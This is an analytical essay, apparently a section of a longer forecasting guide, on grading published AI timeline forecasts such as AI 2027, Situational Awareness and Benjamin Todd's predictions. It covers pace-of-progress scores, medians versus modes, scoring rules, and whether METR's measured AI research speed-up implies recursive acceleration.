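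These dates aren't directly comparable with the forecaster's "50% by 2042", because they are conditional on the panel agreeing by 2100. An expert who held both median views would give a majority for AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (0.80 × 0.50). She would reach 50% after 2050, at the date when her conditional probability reached 62.5%.

Because of the condition, the forecasts also don't show that superforecasters expect AGI sooner than experts do. If superforecasters thought agreement before 2100 was only 60% likely, their overall probability for 2047 would be 30%, and the experts' might well be higher.

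Waiting for a majority can also make the panelists' answers later than their own dates for AGI. If an expert expects AGI in 2045 and thinks most of her colleagues will need five years to accept that it has arrived, she should answer 2050. Another expert who expects both AGI and agreement in 2050 will give the same answer. The panel's membership and standards may also change, and the institute had planned its monthly surveys only until 2028, so somebody would have to organise the vote decades later.

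The adviser could ask panelists for their probability of AGI by 2042, under the institute's definition, and how long they expect a majority to take to recognise it. If the forecaster used the same definition, he could then compare her probability with theirs, although he still couldn't score either in 2028.

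## Case reports: published AI timelines graded while still open

Readers can start checking a forecast of human-level AI early if the forecaster publishes the steps she expects along the way. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a story with dated events that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at a fictional company early in 2027, speed up the company's research and far surpass people by the end of that year. Its authors have graded the early part of the story twice.

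### A scenario is not a median

The scenario describes a single path, and its authors did not think every detail was likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one element, the goals that the AI systems end up with. The authors' median year wasn't 2027 either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the project, had already moved to 2028. The authors kept 2027 in the story because it was still his mode, the year he thought most likely.

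Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029. She could set her most likely story in 2027 while giving only a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by the end of that year. If her median later moves to 2030, a journalist who compares it with the story will report a three-year delay, although her median moved by only one year. According to Longterm Wiki, the project published a correction in January 2026 after media reports misrepresented its forecasts, and said that it had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

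### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The table shows some of the predictions.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
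| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest US rival | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The $500 billion valuation was predicted for about two months after publication but took about six, which by a simple calculation is a third of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench Verified score started at 72% and rose 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace.

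The authors' headline figure was roughly 65%. They grouped 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They preferred categories because they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have. That is a sensible reason, but the choice matters, because a step due after 24 months would take 41 months at 58% and 29 months at 84%.

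Some of the baselines were also uncertain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, this "time horizon" grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model in which coding automation arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

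The forecast of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies scored badly for a different reason. AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because it made the estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By late 2025, the actual speed-up was about what the project had estimated for early 2025.

### The revised pace

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. At that pace, a step due 24 months after publication takes

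24/0.75 = 32 months

and moves from April to December 2027. The authors calculated that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a scenario in which it was due after about 20 months, since 20/0.75 = 27 and 20/0.60 = 33.

Part of the increase from 65% may come from changes to the list of predictions. AI Futures Project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including one for SWE-bench Verified that was far off, and its predictions of computing power for late 2025. It also began to estimate the speed-up from public and internal AI systems separately. Its largest error was now about how much the public cared about AI. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the authors suggested that they should perhaps have left this item out, because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Leaving it out would have raised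 the pace further. A reader replied that the survey figure deserved more trust than the authors' impression that people were talking about AI more. Both points are reasonable, but a grader who reconsiders only the items that went badly will tend to improve the grade.

The written story was wrong about some events that the pace figures do not measure. In the story, by mid-2026 the Chinese government is merging the country's AI projects, and the leading US company is well protected against criminal hackers. The authors judged that neither had happened.

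### Why pace is not a score

A pace figure contains no probabilities. A forecaster who gave the scenario a 90% chance and one who gave it 20% would both receive the same 75%, although a proper scoring rule would give them very different scores. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If one quantity moves at half the predicted pace and another at one and a half times, the average is 100%, the same as if both predictions had been right.

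The figure also has no baseline. Someone who simply extended 2024 trends might have achieved a pace closer to 1 than the authors did. The authors could have been scored only if they had published ranges, such as an 80% interval for the leading company's revenue at the end of 2025.

The last step, converting past pace into future dates, assumes that everything in the story stretches by the same factor. The authors did not fully accept this assumption. In their first grading, they used a constant 65% pace to place the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

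*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more generous. It found that nearly every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and it estimated that reality was about a month behind the forecast. If four months of predicted progress took five, the pace was 80% of what was predicted, and at that pace a step due after 24 months would be six months late.

### Judging the model before the outcome

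In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the calculations behind *AI 2027*. Those calculations modelled the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research better and far faster than the best engineers. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5, the third 4.05 and so on. An infinite number of doublings takes 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so in the model, the AI's horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. The starting point therefore matters little. Ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44, so an AI that needs twenty because its horizon starts a thousand times shorter reaches the target only 11 months later. With a constant doubling time of 5 months, it would be 50 months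 later.

titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for a curve of this shape, and that the one they had shown the public did not match their own model. The authors had argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one day to two.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and offered titotal a $500 reward, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Another critic objected that the starting horizon made almost no difference, and was told that his own chart had medians from 2027 to 2035. Another participant defended the model as a check that the authors' views were reasonable, and said it had never been the source of those views. If so, a flaw in the model doesn't show that the date is wrong, but the model also gives a sceptic little reason to accept the date.

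The model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. The replacement model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. A major reason was that it predicted AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

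### The authors' medians in 2026

The authors' timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened during 2026. The table gives the dates by which each author saw a 50% chance that a milestone would be reached. An automated coder (AC) is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

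| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The first two rows use the same milestone, so their dates are comparable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists what changed between them. New models had kept to METR's faster recent trend, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo's date also moved because he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

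The April and August rows are not comparable because both the milestone and the condition changed. In August the authors specified that their forecasts assumed progress as fast as technically feasible. Before that, they had not settled whether to account for government intervention, and some of them had left it out.

They also added two ways of dating the automated coder, one from revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. The second is simple enough to reproduce. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a requirement of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the speed-up above 1. The wait is then

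5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

which ends in May 2028. If the present speed-up were 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months. If it were the 4 that Anthropic's employees reported, it would be 13. This one input can move the date from September 2027 to April 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he had guessed the inputs to all three methods, and the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

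### The November revision

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) adds that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. Human researchers remained in control. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public version.

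Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, about what 80% of the extra 0.9 would give. They considered this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

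"Five months ahead" refers only to how much AI accelerates AI progress, which had been one of the weakest items in both gradings. The August pace of 70–90% was an average of many quantities, so the new figure does not mean that this pace had risen above 100%.

The post also reports a probability forecast that may have failed. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If the speed-up did reach 1.7, the log penalty is at least −ln 0.04 = 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. But the measured speed-up is an estimate that rests partly on a guess, and at the bottom of METR's range it was below 1.7.

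Lifland and colleagues then kept the old model and selected only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This result depends on a small and unusual share of the model's runs, and the model had just been badly wrong for reasons they could not establish. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 and are probably a safer guide.

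Other readers of METR's report revised their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought many forecasters were making updates they should have made months earlier. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document six weeks before. The document came too late for the August forecasts, but anyone who read it in late September had a reason to revise before METR's report appeared. As explained with the movement test, a jump in a median date can't by itself show that forecasters were slow.

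In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend itself. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, while METR's report covered only Anthropic. Both findings could be correct if AI is improving quickly at measurable tasks and slowly at messier ones.

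If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people may disagree about whether a "substantial" slowdown occurred, which is the problem described earlier for conditional forecasts. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading company leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he later joined the Forecasting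 Research Institute's expert panel.

His own formal forecasts included these.

| Question | Todd's forecast | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
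| Leading AI companies' yearly revenue rate | $225 billion by end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July |

Todd counts three of his five forecasts as within his intervals and two as misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts is a small sample. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. Both misses were also on benchmarks that tend to rise together, so they are not independent evidence. The size of one miss depends on the problem set. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro, while the institute had reported 33%, but both figures exceed his forecast.

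Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he placed many forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and the faster trend continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by the same number of percentage points each time. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is better evidence for a later rise from 10% to 20% than for one from 10% to 12%.

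The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

His finding that most forecasts were too slow is probably right for benchmarks and revenue, where the gaps are large and several groups made the same error. The ranking of the groups depends more on his choices. He wrote in October about forecasts due in December, so his list, like other early gradings, is biased towards forecasts that were too low. His own revenue forecast may still turn out too high. He and most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Splitting that forecast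 into separate ones for growth, wages and unemployment would reduce the share of forecasts that were too slow.

The verdict on company leaders also depends on whether their error is measured in months or as a ratio. If an event predicted in six months takes eighteen, progress has run at a third of the predicted pace, which is worse than the 65% in the first grading of *AI 2027*. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic. That is fair if one counts months of delay, but much less so if the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, since an event predicted in ten years would then take thirty.

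### Predictions that came too early

Other forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised the company for publishing no intermediate predictions, worked out what progress the forecast would require before 2027, and judged the prediction unlikely to come true. Readers could then check actual progress against those steps before the deadline.

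*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. The grader also stated what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

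Even a grader with fixed rules has to decide how much a partial success counts. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. Judging skill from either figure also requires some estimate of how hard the predictions were.

### What early success says about a feedback loop

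The early part of *AI 2027* mostly continues existing trends. The later part depends on a feedback loop in which better AI improves AI research, which then produces still better AI. Someone who expected the trends to continue but doubted the loop could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025. Accurate predictions for that year therefore favour both forecasts over a forecast that AI would stall, but hardly help to choose between the two.

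METR's report is more relevant because it estimates the loop's first step. But AI can speed up research without progress accelerating indefinitely. Suppose each generation of AI makes research 30% faster than the last. If each generation also requires 20% more research, it takes 1.2/1.3 = 92% as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If each requires 40% more, it takes 1.4/1.3 = 108% as long, and progress slows down. AI contributes a lot in both cases, so a single measurement of its contribution doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

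METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic removed the analysis of them from the public report, so outsiders can't assess how carefully METR looked. The adviser would learn more from repeated measurements of the time between equal improvements than from another grading of 2025. If that time keeps shrinking, at several companies and on real work as well as benchmarks, the later dates in a scenario like *AI 2027* become much more credible. If it stops shrinking while AI does a growing share of the research, *AI 2027* will have been right about the first step but wrong about the explosion it predicted would follow.
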